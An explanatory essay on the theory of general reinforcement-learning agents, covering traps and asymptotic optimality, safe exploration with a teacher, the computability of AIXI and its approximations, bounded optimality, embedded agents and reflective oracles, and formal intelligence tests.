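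Suppose the mower passes the edge of the pond every day. Driving forward for five steps from there sinks it 10% of the time, and otherwise it gets muddy and backs out. The first half of the proof shows that the mower must keep driving in:

1. Suppose it takes the first step towards the water only three times in its life.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth such step, and from then on gives a reward of 1 forever.
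3. The mower never takes a fourth step, so it sees the same history in both environments. But in the second one, it is a single step away from a value of 1 every time it reaches the edge, while its own value stays below 1 by a fixed amount.
4. The gap therefore keeps coming back, and the mower fails the strong standard. To meet it, the mower must take the first step infinitely often.
5. The same argument then applies to the second step, each time the mower has taken the first, and so on up to the fifth.

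The proof proceeds one step at a time because a distant heaven might not be worth the unrewarded steps needed to reach it. With γ = 0.9, a heaven that begins after five such steps is worth only 0.59, so a mower that already earns 0.8 per step could reasonably decline it.

If each full drive has at least a 10% chance of sinking the mower, its chance of surviving 22 drives is below 10%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The mower can avoid eventually sinking only if the pond becomes inaccessible, for example because someone fences it off.

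Seeing a hundred other mowers sink would not change this. In some computable environment, those hundred mowers sink and the next one to drive in receives high reward from then on. A standard that does not weight environments treats this one like any other, however absurd it is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never found out, but an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump.

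An agent that meets only the weak standard is slightly safer, because it must try everything possible only in situations that take up a lasting share of its time. A mower that reaches the pond once every thousand steps will still sink. If it reaches the pond only at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on, the weak standard allows it to stay on the grass, but the strong standard doesn't. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this way, even in environments where the value can approach 1. AIQI aims only at approximate optimality, which the theorem doesn't cover, but its fixed chance of acting at random has the same effect.

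Cohen, Catt and Hutter left "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. This makes the theorem more alarming, since the event could just as well be the mower running over a child. If destruction instead becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing many other abilities too. They note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means of self-destruction. "Incapacitated" is too strong for simpler cases. They concede that it doesn't suit a chess program, and a mower fenced off from the pond loses almost none of its other abilities, though whoever builds the fence must already know where the danger is.

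Leike had concluded in 2016 that asymptotic optimality was the only nontrivial standard for general environments that doesn't depend on a prior. He also warned that it gives agents no incentive to avoid traps, and that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it hides a treasure. Nobody should want an agent to meet this standard in a dangerous world, and the later theorem makes Leike's warning precise.

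### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

The usual response is to assume that there are no permanent traps. Leike's version, called recoverability, compares two agents at step t. One has followed the best policy from the start. The other has followed some policy π, however bad, and only now switches to the best one. Writing V*ₜ for the best value still possible at step t, he requires that

sup over all π of | E[V*ₜ after following the best policy] − E[V*ₜ after following π] | → 0 as t → ∞

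Here "sup" means the condition must hold even for the most damaging π. The choice between A and B violates this condition, because a wrong first step leaves a difference of 1 forever.

Leike proved that if the environment is recoverable and the agent's expected gap goes to zero, its regret is sublinear. Recoverability ensures that past mistakes hardly reduce what the agent can still get, and asymptotic optimality ensures that it gets nearly all of that. What remains is to convert a statement about discounted values into one about plain totals, which takes three conditions on the discount function:

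- Every step has a positive weight. Otherwise the agent could waste the steps that don't count.
- The weights never increase. Otherwise the agent could take its losses at steps with low weights.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise the agent could keep spending a fixed share of its life exploring.

Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable computable environment. But sublinear regret doesn't guarantee that an agent's value converges to the best possible. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0. An agent that plays the bad one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses 20 units in its first million steps. Yet with γ = 0.9, its value is at least 0.1 below the best possible at each of those steps, no matter how long it runs.

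Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step in one room and 0 everywhere else, and it takes five steps to walk back to that room. Every mistake loses the agent little reward, since it can always return. But because the horizon never grows, those five steps matter as much later as they do at the start. The table gives the best possible value for an agent five steps away from the room, compared with 1 for an agent already inside.

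| Step | Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Weights e^(−√k)/√k |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 0.998 |

In the first column, the difference never shrinks, so the environment isn't recoverable in Leike's sense. In the second, the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, and the difference disappears. Leike pointed out that if the horizon grows without limit, every partially observed process with finitely many states is recoverable as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other.

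Without recoverability, regret can be linear even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. Suppose the first action earns either 1 immediately and 0.5 at every later step, or nothing immediately and 0.6 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the first option has a value of 0.55 and the second 0.54, so the optimal policy takes the first. Over a million steps, it earns about 100,000 less than the alternative.

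The assumption that the world has no traps excludes cases like the pond. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare it with the common assumption that measurement errors follow a bell curve. An algorithm built for such errors often does only slightly worse when they follow some other pattern, but an algorithm built for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe. A designer can make the assumption true by training the agent in a simulator or a laboratory, where someone can reset it after every accident. This works for a fixed task, but an agent for arbitrary problems will eventually face situations that nobody simulated.

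### Trusting the prior

A Bayesian agent avoids some traps because it weighs the chance of ruin against the chance of gain. Suppose its present value is v, and an untried action leads to heaven with probability q, to hell with probability r, and otherwise changes nothing. Trying it is worthwhile only if

q · (1 − v) > r · v

At v = 0.5, heaven has to be more likely than hell, and at v = 0.9 it has to be more than nine times as likely, because the agent has more to lose and less to gain. A sensible person reasons the same way about jumping off a roof. By this reasoning, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks much better, even though it made AIXI fail both versions of asymptotic optimality. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call it reasonable given their theorem.

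The agent gives up any guarantee about the environment it is actually in. Between A and B, it goes in whichever direction its prior favours, and if the prior is wrong it loses everything. Experience won't reliably correct the prior either. An agent that wrongly believes a pond is harmless finds out by sinking, and one that wrongly believes a harmless button leads to hell never presses it, so it never finds out. The dogmatic prior keeps AIXI on a foolish policy in this second way.

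The prior does better when the agent can learn about dangers without running into them. A mower that sees other mowers sink will give more weight to environments where ponds are dangerous. Unlike an asymptotically optimal mower, it can act on what it has seen, although this requires others to have taken the risk first.

### Assuming the worst

Another response is to distrust the unknown, which is the opposite of what the optimistic agents do. In their survey of methods for safe exploration, Cohen, Catt and Hutter list one in which the agent considers all the transition probabilities that fit the data to a chosen level of confidence, and picks the policy with the best worst case.

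Suppose the mower earns 0.5 per step on its lawn and has never entered the meadow behind the hedge. It assigns 98% probability to the meadow being worth 0.9 per step and 2% to it being a swamp worth nothing. A Bayesian mower goes through the hedge because the expected value there is 0.88 per step. A pessimistic mower that considers both possibilities plausible stays on the lawn forever.

This rule cannot rank policies when it is applied to all computable environments. Whatever has happened so far, and whatever the agent does next, some computable environment fits the history and gives a reward of 0 from then on, so every policy has the same worst case. The designer must therefore exclude the less plausible environments. If the mower ignores environments with a probability below 5%, it enters the meadow, but if it ignores only those below 1%, it stays at home. The weights then matter as much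 as they do for a Bayesian agent, and the designer also has to choose a threshold.

A milder rule on the same list permits only actions that the agent can probably undo. The mower could then explore any ground it can reverse out of, but it would have to identify that ground before driving onto it. The rule also forbids useful but irreversible actions, such as felling a dead tree or breaking an egg.

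### Learning from a teacher

A teacher can provide evidence about danger that the agent didn't have to gather itself, which the prior and the worst case lack. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that leaves its exploration to a teacher, or "mentor". At each step, Mentee either lets the teacher choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Like Inq, it is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, but it considers what it would learn about both the environment and the teacher's habits by letting the teacher act for some number of steps.

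Suppose the effective horizon stays bounded and Mentee's hypotheses include the teacher's policy. Then, with probability 1, the chance that Mentee asks the teacher goes to zero, just as Inq's chance of exploring does, and in the long run Mentee's value is at least as high as the teacher's. This holds in all computable environments, even if the teacher is far from optimal.

They tested Mentee in 10 × 10 grids where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. All the agents knew that a cell might hold a trap. The teacher knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own teacher, while asking the teacher on about 7% of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into a trap.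 So a teacher can help just by avoiding traps, though the grids were small and this teacher knew where every trap was.

Mentee's guarantee has the same defect as asymptotic optimality. It compares Mentee's reward with what the teacher would earn from Mentee's present position, so if Mentee has fallen into a trap, a teacher in the same trap would do no better and the guarantee still holds. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. Mentee could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

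#### Guarantees that count the damage

Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) avoids this defect in environments with finitely many states. Her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the teacher take that action there. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent's average regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The teacher can be mediocre, but must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The method also assumes a finite number of hypotheses about the environment, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of states. An agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice, so it couldn't wait for a demonstration in each one.

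Plaut and colleagues extended this approach to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, some of which the agent can never leave. The agent is never reset and never sees its rewards. It sees the state, which is a list of n numbers, and can ask the teacher what to do there. Regret is the teacher's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each continues from wherever its own actions lead. If the teacher would have gone to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, because regret includes the reward the agent loses after it is trapped.

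The central assumption is local generalization. Write P(s, a) for the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s, and π(s) for the teacher's action in s. For any two states s and s′,

‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

The left side is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, and L is a constant. Doing what the teacher would do in a similar state is therefore almost as safe as doing the right thing. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the teacher's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. In the main version of the theorem, they further assume that the next state is drawn from a spread-out distribution, so an adversary can't pick it exactly.

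For a lifetime of T steps, the agent works as follows:

1. It predicts the teacher's action by a weighted vote of the policies in the class.
2. It looks for the most similar state in which it has asked because the state was unfamiliar and the teacher took the predicted action. If that state is further away than ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), it asks again and does what the teacher says.
3. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.
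4. It also asks at about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) randomly chosen steps, and uses the answers to improve the vote.

Suppose the state is a single number and the agent lives for a million steps. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the agent asks the teacher at about 32,000 random steps, which keeps its wrong predictions to about 32. Each wrong prediction is still an action that the teacher took in a state less than 0.001 away, so by local generalization it changes the probabilities by at most 0.001 · L. Over the agent's life, these changes add up to at most about 0.03 · L, which goes to zero as the lifetime T grows. Even if every error were permanent and affected all one million rewards, the expected loss would be about 3% of them.

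In general, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is sublinear for any n, so the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an infinite number of states that doesn't assume mistakes are recoverable. But the rate depends heavily on n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound divided by T is T^(-1/(2n+2)), which shrinks much more slowly when n is large.

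| Numbers needed to describe a state | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 29% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

With 100 numbers, the figure falls to 10% only after 10²⁰² steps, and a small camera image contains thousands of numbers. Much of the difficulty comes from having to collect answers throughout an n-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

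The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good description of the states would place the two spots far apart. This is a fair reply, but whoever designs the description must then know which small differences are dangerous, and that is a large part of knowing where the traps are. They compare measuring similarity perfectly to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

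### Whether a teacher makes an agent less general

Lattimore and Hutter's agent was supposed to know nothing at the start and learn any task by itself. An agent with a teacher no longer learns by itself, and how much generality it loses depends on what it takes from the teacher.

Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from the teacher's actions, so their theorem guarantees no more than the teacher's own performance. Kosoy's agent can become optimal, but only by choosing the best of what the teacher might do anyway. Mentee can go further because it sees its own rewards, so it is limited by what the teacher's behavior reveals rather than by how well the teacher performs. In the up/down example, a teacher who occasionally goes down seven times in a row, without ever profiting from it, shows Mentee everything it needs to earn 1 at every step. But if the teacher always goes up, Mentee may earn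 1/2 forever.

The teacher can therefore be far less capable than the agent eventually becomes, as long as the teacher avoids disaster. Demonstrating is also easier than supervising. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that a teacher might never carry out a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to recognize the danger if an agent began it. The learning method stays general because its teacher can be a pilot for flying and a surgeon for operations.

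People learn in much the same way. Parents spend years keeping a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring them might lead to a broken arm but not death. We don't consider adults less intelligent for having had this help, and requiring a general agent to learn without any would demand more than people can do.

An agent that relies on a teacher to avoid traps is less general, because it can only do so on problems for which a teacher exists. A person who is careful in a garden may be reckless in a chemical plant, and a teacher who could be trusted in every computable environment would already have solved most of the problem of traps. This hardly matters for tasks that people do safely every day, but on a dangerous problem that nobody has handled before, the agent has no one to ask and must rely on its prior alone.

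## Agents with limited computation inside a larger world

An agent that relies on its prior still has to work out which action is best under that prior. No computer can do this exactly for AIXI, but some incomputable problems are harder than others.

### Degrees of incomputability

Telling whether any given program will eventually stop is a classic incomputable problem, but a computer can still get the right answer in the limit. It runs the program, answers "no" while the program is running, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. The last answer is always right, but nobody can be sure that a "no" is the last answer. Theorists call a problem limit computable if some program's successive answers settle on the right one, or come as close to it as desired, even if nobody can tell when.

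Telling whether a program stops on every possible input is harder still. However many inputs we check, the program might run forever on a later one, and if it is still running on an input we are checking, it may yet stop. No program, even one that can keep revising its answers, settles on the right answer in every case.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argued that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be a useful guide for practical research. They proved that AIXI is not computable for any reference machine. If a program could calculate AIXI's actions, some computable environment would give a reward of 0 until the agent did something AIXI wouldn't do, and 1 forever after that. AIXI would give this environment some positive weight, say 0.001. AIXI would receive no reward there, so the value it expected from following its own policy would eventually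 fall below 0.001. But the environment would still fit the history, so deviating from that policy would have an expected value of at least 0.001. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

AIXI may not be limit computable either, partly because actions can tie. If going up and going down are both worth exactly 0.6, a program's estimates of the two values can overtake each other forever, so its choice never settles. An agent that accepts a small error ε can avoid this problem by keeping its current choice until another action looks better by at least ε/2. Since the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching.

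A more serious obstacle is that some environments end. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action 2 gives 0.01 and then rewards of 0 forever. AIXI takes action 2. To apply this definition, an agent must determine which environments never end, which is as hard as determining whether a program stops on every input. Leike and Hutter proved that on some reference machines, no program can approximate this version of AIXI in the limit, even if a small error is allowed.

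Leike and Hutter then redefined value so that every reward counts, whether or not the environment later ends. Under this definition, a version of AIXI that comes within ε of the best value is limit computable on every reference machine. They proved only that the exact version is incomputable. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), they also modified BayesExp into a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

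Limit computability is a weak guarantee for an agent that has to act. Even after a century of calculation, a machine might recommend an action with no sign of whether it would later recommend a different one. If a program could calculate how long to wait for the final answer, it could wait that long, and the agent would be computable, not just limit computable.

### Why a general predictor cannot be simple

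AIXI takes only a few lines of mathematics to define, but no computable agent can be almost as general and almost as simple. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that this is impossible even for prediction. Putnam had argued that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, and Legg showed that a short program can generate such a sequence. The program runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so it needs only the predictor's code and a few more instructions. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program is therefore wrong about every bit of some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor.

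A predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must therefore be a program of at least about n bits itself. Letting the predictor make random choices doesn't remove this requirement, and neither does limiting computation time, because reversing a prediction takes almost no time.

Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. Suppose a predictor contains the number of programs up to n bits long that produce an infinite sequence. It can run all the programs up to that length in parallel until that many have produced enough output, then predict using one whose output matches the sequence so far. The number takes only about n bits to write down, but no program can calculate it for every n.

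Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if it starts with a million random bits. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Legg added that beyond a moderate level, mathematicians run into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements have no proof within a given system of axioms. This limits what anyone can prove about powerful predictors, even though they exist.

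The theorem rules out a short formula that a computer could run, without prior knowledge, to learn everything up to a high level of complexity. But it doesn't require engineers to write a million bits by hand. A short learning program that has absorbed a large body of data counts as a complex predictor, because the data are part of it. The sequences that such a program fails to predict are also artificial.

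### Two scaled-down versions of AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter described a computable relative of AIXI called AIXItl. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps of computation per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own expected reward. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Search all proofs up to a chosen length for ones showing that a program never overestimates its expected reward.
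2. Discard every program that has no such proof.
3. At each step of the interaction, run all the remaining programs on the history.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

AIXItl needs the proofs because a worthless program could otherwise take control by always estimating the maximum reward. AIXItl's own estimate is at least as high as that of any other program within the same limits that has a short enough proof.

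AIXItl is far too slow to use in practice. It takes up to about t · 2^l steps to choose each action. If l is 100 bits, enough for about 12 typed characters, there are about 10³⁰ programs. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ of them per second would need more than 30,000 years to choose one action, and every ten extra bits would multiply that time by about 1,000. The search for proofs also takes exponential time.

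*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives up most of AIXI's generality to produce an agent that can run. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the mixture of all computable environments with a mixture of much simpler models. Each model is a tree that predicts the next bit of the history from the most recent bits. The smallest tree uses no earlier bits, and each level of branching adds one bit from further back.

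The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D with a technique from data compression called context-tree weighting. As *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) explains, it calculates a probability for the bits seen at each node n above the maximum depth:

P(n) = ½ · F(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1)

F(n) is estimated from how often 0 and 1 have followed the bits that lead to node n, and n0 and n1 are the two nodes that look one bit further back. The formula gives equal weight to stopping at n and to looking further back. With D = 2, the tree that ignores the past gets weight 1/2 and the other four trees get 1/8 each, so the method favours simplicity much as a universal prior does. With D = 6 there are about 210 billion trees, but the agent updates only seven nodes for each new bit.

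To choose an action, the agent uses the mixture to simulate random futures, concentrating on actions that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. Without being given the rules, it came close to optimal play in several small games, including tic-tac-toe, biased rock-paper-scissors and three-card poker. Kim and Lee later used the last two to test AIQI. In a version of Pac-Man where it saw only part of the maze, the agent learned to find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after a power pill made them vulnerable.

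These results showed that a theory about incomputable agents could lead to a working program, but today's leading systems developed from large neural networks instead. MC-AIXI-CTW also can't learn patterns that reach further back than its trees. If the trees cover only the last three steps, for example, it can't tell the fourth consecutive down from the seventh, so it can't predict when the reward in the up/down example will appear.

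### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines optimality relative to a particular machine instead of an ideal agent. A program is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments.

Suppose a robot has two seconds to read the address on each letter before the letter reaches the end of a conveyor belt. One program takes one second and reads 80% of addresses correctly. Another would read 95% correctly, but it takes three seconds, so it never finishes in time and the first program is better. On a machine twice as fast, the second program takes only 1.5 seconds and is better.

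A machine with a fixed amount of memory can run only finitely many different programs, so at least one of them must have the highest expected reward and therefore be bounded optimal. The memory limit also rules out the enormous lookup tables that are a problem for universal intelligence, so a program that does well in many environments has to exploit their patterns.

The definition doesn't specify which environments to consider or how much weight to give each. If the weights come from program lengths, the best program still depends on the reference machine. Finding the best program is also extremely hard, since even 1,000 bits of memory can hold any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs. Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct provably bounded-optimal agents, but only for a class of designs that can be searched efficiently.

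Russell and Subramanian also defined a more lenient standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program for the original machine in all sufficiently difficult environments. Designers therefore don't have to find the last few percent of speed. Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a way to characterize the whole field of AI, though they acknowledged that this characterization might not last. Bounded optimality precisely defines a goal for designers of an agent meant to solve arbitrary problems, but it doesn't provide a general method for achieving that goal.

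### Agents that never finish learning

A small program in a complicated world cannot represent most of that world. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton called this the big world hypothesis in 2024. According to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should instead keep adjusting an approximate one to its latest experience, a process researchers call tracking.

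Suppose an agent has to predict a sequence of 1,000 ones, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones and so on, but can remember only one bit. If it always guesses the same digit, it is right half the time. If it guesses that the latest digit will repeat, it is right 99.9% of the time. An agent with enough memory to count to 1,000 could learn the pattern and stop making mistakes, but the one-bit agent has to correct its guess every time the digit changes.

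A limited agent also has to decide what to forget. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that a good agent must take in, keep and discard the right information. They found that existing tests of continual learning, in which an agent must learn throughout its life, often change the data in unnatural ways and don't properly represent a small agent in a big world.

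In 2023, David Abel and colleagues proposed a definition of continual learning that treats every agent as if it were searching through a set of basic behaviours. An agent that settles on one of them has stopped learning, and a problem requires continual learning if all the best agents keep searching forever. Whether an agent ever stops therefore depends on which behaviours are in the set. If they are "always guess 1" and "always guess 0", the one-bit agent switches between them forever. If the set also includes "guess the latest outcome", the same agent, with the same policy, has followed that behaviour from the start and has nothing left to learn.

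The big world hypothesis exposes a weakness of asymptotic optimality, which compares an agent with the best possible policy even if that policy wouldn't fit in the agent's memory. But the hypothesis doesn't specify an agent, because it leaves open what to remember and how quickly to forget. Bounded optimality settles both questions in principle, since the best program for a given memory and range of environments must include some way of forgetting.

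Some researchers represent a big world by capping the agent's memory or the amount of information it can hold. *The World Is Bigger!* argues that such caps may not capture the idea well, and that making the agent part of its environment is more natural. The limit then follows because an environment has more capacity than any agent inside it.

### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI depends on the assumption that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy, which fails when the agent is part of that environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running his mind. A mower built this way could learn that water stops other mowers, but it couldn't consider that water leaking into its own computer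 might change how it chooses its actions.

AIXI's class of environments also excludes any world that contains AIXI, because every environment in the class has a program that calculates or approximates its probabilities, and no such program can reproduce AIXI's behavior. When two AIXIs interact, each is part of the other's environment, so both assign zero weight to the true environment. Realizability therefore fails, and AIXI is no longer guaranteed to learn to predict its rewards.

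A direct remedy is for the agent to assume that a single program generates the whole history, including its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter analysed an agent that does this, which they call joint AIXI. They considered an environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, because "copy the action" is a very short program. But for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, however long it learns.

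Unlike ordinary AIXI, joint AIXI weights each candidate by how well it predicted both the actions and the rewards. A candidate that is always right about the rewards can therefore lose weight for predicting the actions badly. Joint AIXI's probabilities can also add up to less than 1, as ordinary AIXI's can. Wyeth and Hutter showed that rescaling them to add up to 1 is enough for joint AIXI to learn any deterministic environment. Whether this also works for environments that involve chance is an open question.

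The failure may never occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter proved it for incomputable sequences of actions chosen by an adversary, and they don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce one. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model in 2012, in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this model covers every problem of embeddedness but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

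### Agents that predict each other

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show why it is hard for agents to include each other in their beliefs. Each of two players earns more in any round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects against it, and then to defect forever. The best response is a policy of the same kind, so each player's real policy is among those the other considers possible.

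This stops working if the players also consider tit for tat, a policy that copies the opponent's last move. The best response may then be a policy that isn't on the list. Adding it changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best responses again. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

The solution relies on a hypothetical oracle, described in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where the program can consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. For example, a program could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2 and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always said yes, the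 program would always output 0, and if the oracle always said no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. Instead, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition allows either answer when the true probability equals p.

Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that such an oracle exists. Leike and colleagues used it to define a class that contains all computable policies and Bayesian agents with beliefs about the class, which solves the grain of truth problem. They also proved that one reflective oracle is limit computable. To compute it in the limit, a program can tabulate approximate answers to the first k questions and run the programs in those questions for k steps to check for contradictions. It then moves on to k + 1 questions, backtracking whenever it reaches a dead end.

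If the players know the rules of the game, Bayesian agents with a grain of truth eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only its own policy. If they also have to learn the rules, they may not, because a Bayesian agent may avoid the actions it would need to learn from. Agents that use Thompson sampling still come close to an equilibrium in any unknown computable game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, answering a question left open in the work on Self-AIXI.

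Wyeth and Hutter consider a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. The oracle makes the agent powerful enough to predict a world that contains agents like itself. The approach's main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so its implications for an agent that could improve its own program are unclear. The big world hypothesis instead concerns an agent much too small to represent its world.

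### Agents that learn about themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents whose hypotheses are whole universes. Each universe is a program that generates both the agent's own actions and everything it observes. The agent is therefore uncertain about its own policy, and its actions can be evidence about the rest of the universe.

This changes what it does in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.75, mutual defection gives each 0.25, and if only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that considers the other's choice independent of its own always gains 0.25 by defecting. If it instead believes that the other will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 0.75q and defecting is worth 1 − 0.75q, so it should cooperate if q is above 2/3.

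Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Causal decision theory recommends defection because one player's choice has no effect on the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which is cooperation if the players are similar enough. The paper argues that the causal view suits an agent that acts on the world from outside, but that an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the world and should count as evidence about it.

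An agent with a simplicity prior will start with some expectation that other agents resemble it. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of one agent takes only a little more than 1,000, because the program can use the same code twice. This expectation is reasonable when many AI systems share the same underlying model, but an agent that wrongly expects a stranger to cooperate will earn nothing when the stranger defects.

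The paper also introduces an alternative to the reflective oracle. When a program never gives an answer, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily to 0 or 1. The new oracle answers questions about the agent's own mixture and leaves this probability out, as Solomonoff's method does. But it requires all the agents to share the same prior and limits how many questions each can ask before it acts, so each can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

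An agent whose beliefs contain a grain of truth can still fail if it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. For any such number, there is a reference machine and a computable environment for which the agent never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs. Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead, can fail this way, though its designers had expected such failures only in exotic cases. Agents that plan further and further ahead avoid the problem.

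Learning about oneself can also make dogmatic beliefs worse. Ordinary AIXI may never press a button because it believes the button leads to hell. An embedded agent may believe the button is harmless but that only agents in hellish universes ever press it. Pressing the button would then be evidence that the agent is in a hellish universe, so it never presses the button and never tests its belief. Thompson sampling or another form of active exploration could correct the mistake, but it would expose the agent to traps again.

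## Tests derived from formal definitions of general ability

No computer can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because the score covers infinitely many environments and weights them by Kolmogorov complexity. A usable test needs a computable measure of complexity, a finite sample of environments, and a time limit for each one.

### Sequence problems and the anytime test

José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, asks the test-taker to continue sequences, as many IQ tests do. An easy problem is a, d, g, j, …, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …, which continues with g because it alternates between the alphabet backwards and every second letter forwards.

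The C-test calculates how difficult a sequence is from the pattern itself. It uses a measure by Leonid Levin that counts running time as well as program length:

Kt(x) = the lowest value of (length of p in bits + log₂ of the steps p takes), over all programs p that print x

The measure adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 30, and doubling its running time adds only 1. Including running time makes the measure computable. To check whether a sequence scores at most 30, a computer can run every 20-bit program for 1,024 steps, every 21-bit program for 512 steps, and so on, and then stop. The search is still slow: according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, the C-test had to run over two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

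The C-test also leaves out ambiguous sequences by requiring the simplest explanation to be much simpler than any other. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 would qualify, because "add 2" is far shorter than the formula that continues it with 58.

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reported that the C-test gave reasonable results on people. They knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test. Their main objection was that the test is passive, since the sequence stays the same whatever the test-taker answers. A program could get full marks without ever having to decide whether to give up a guaranteed reward to look for a better one, as in the up/down example.

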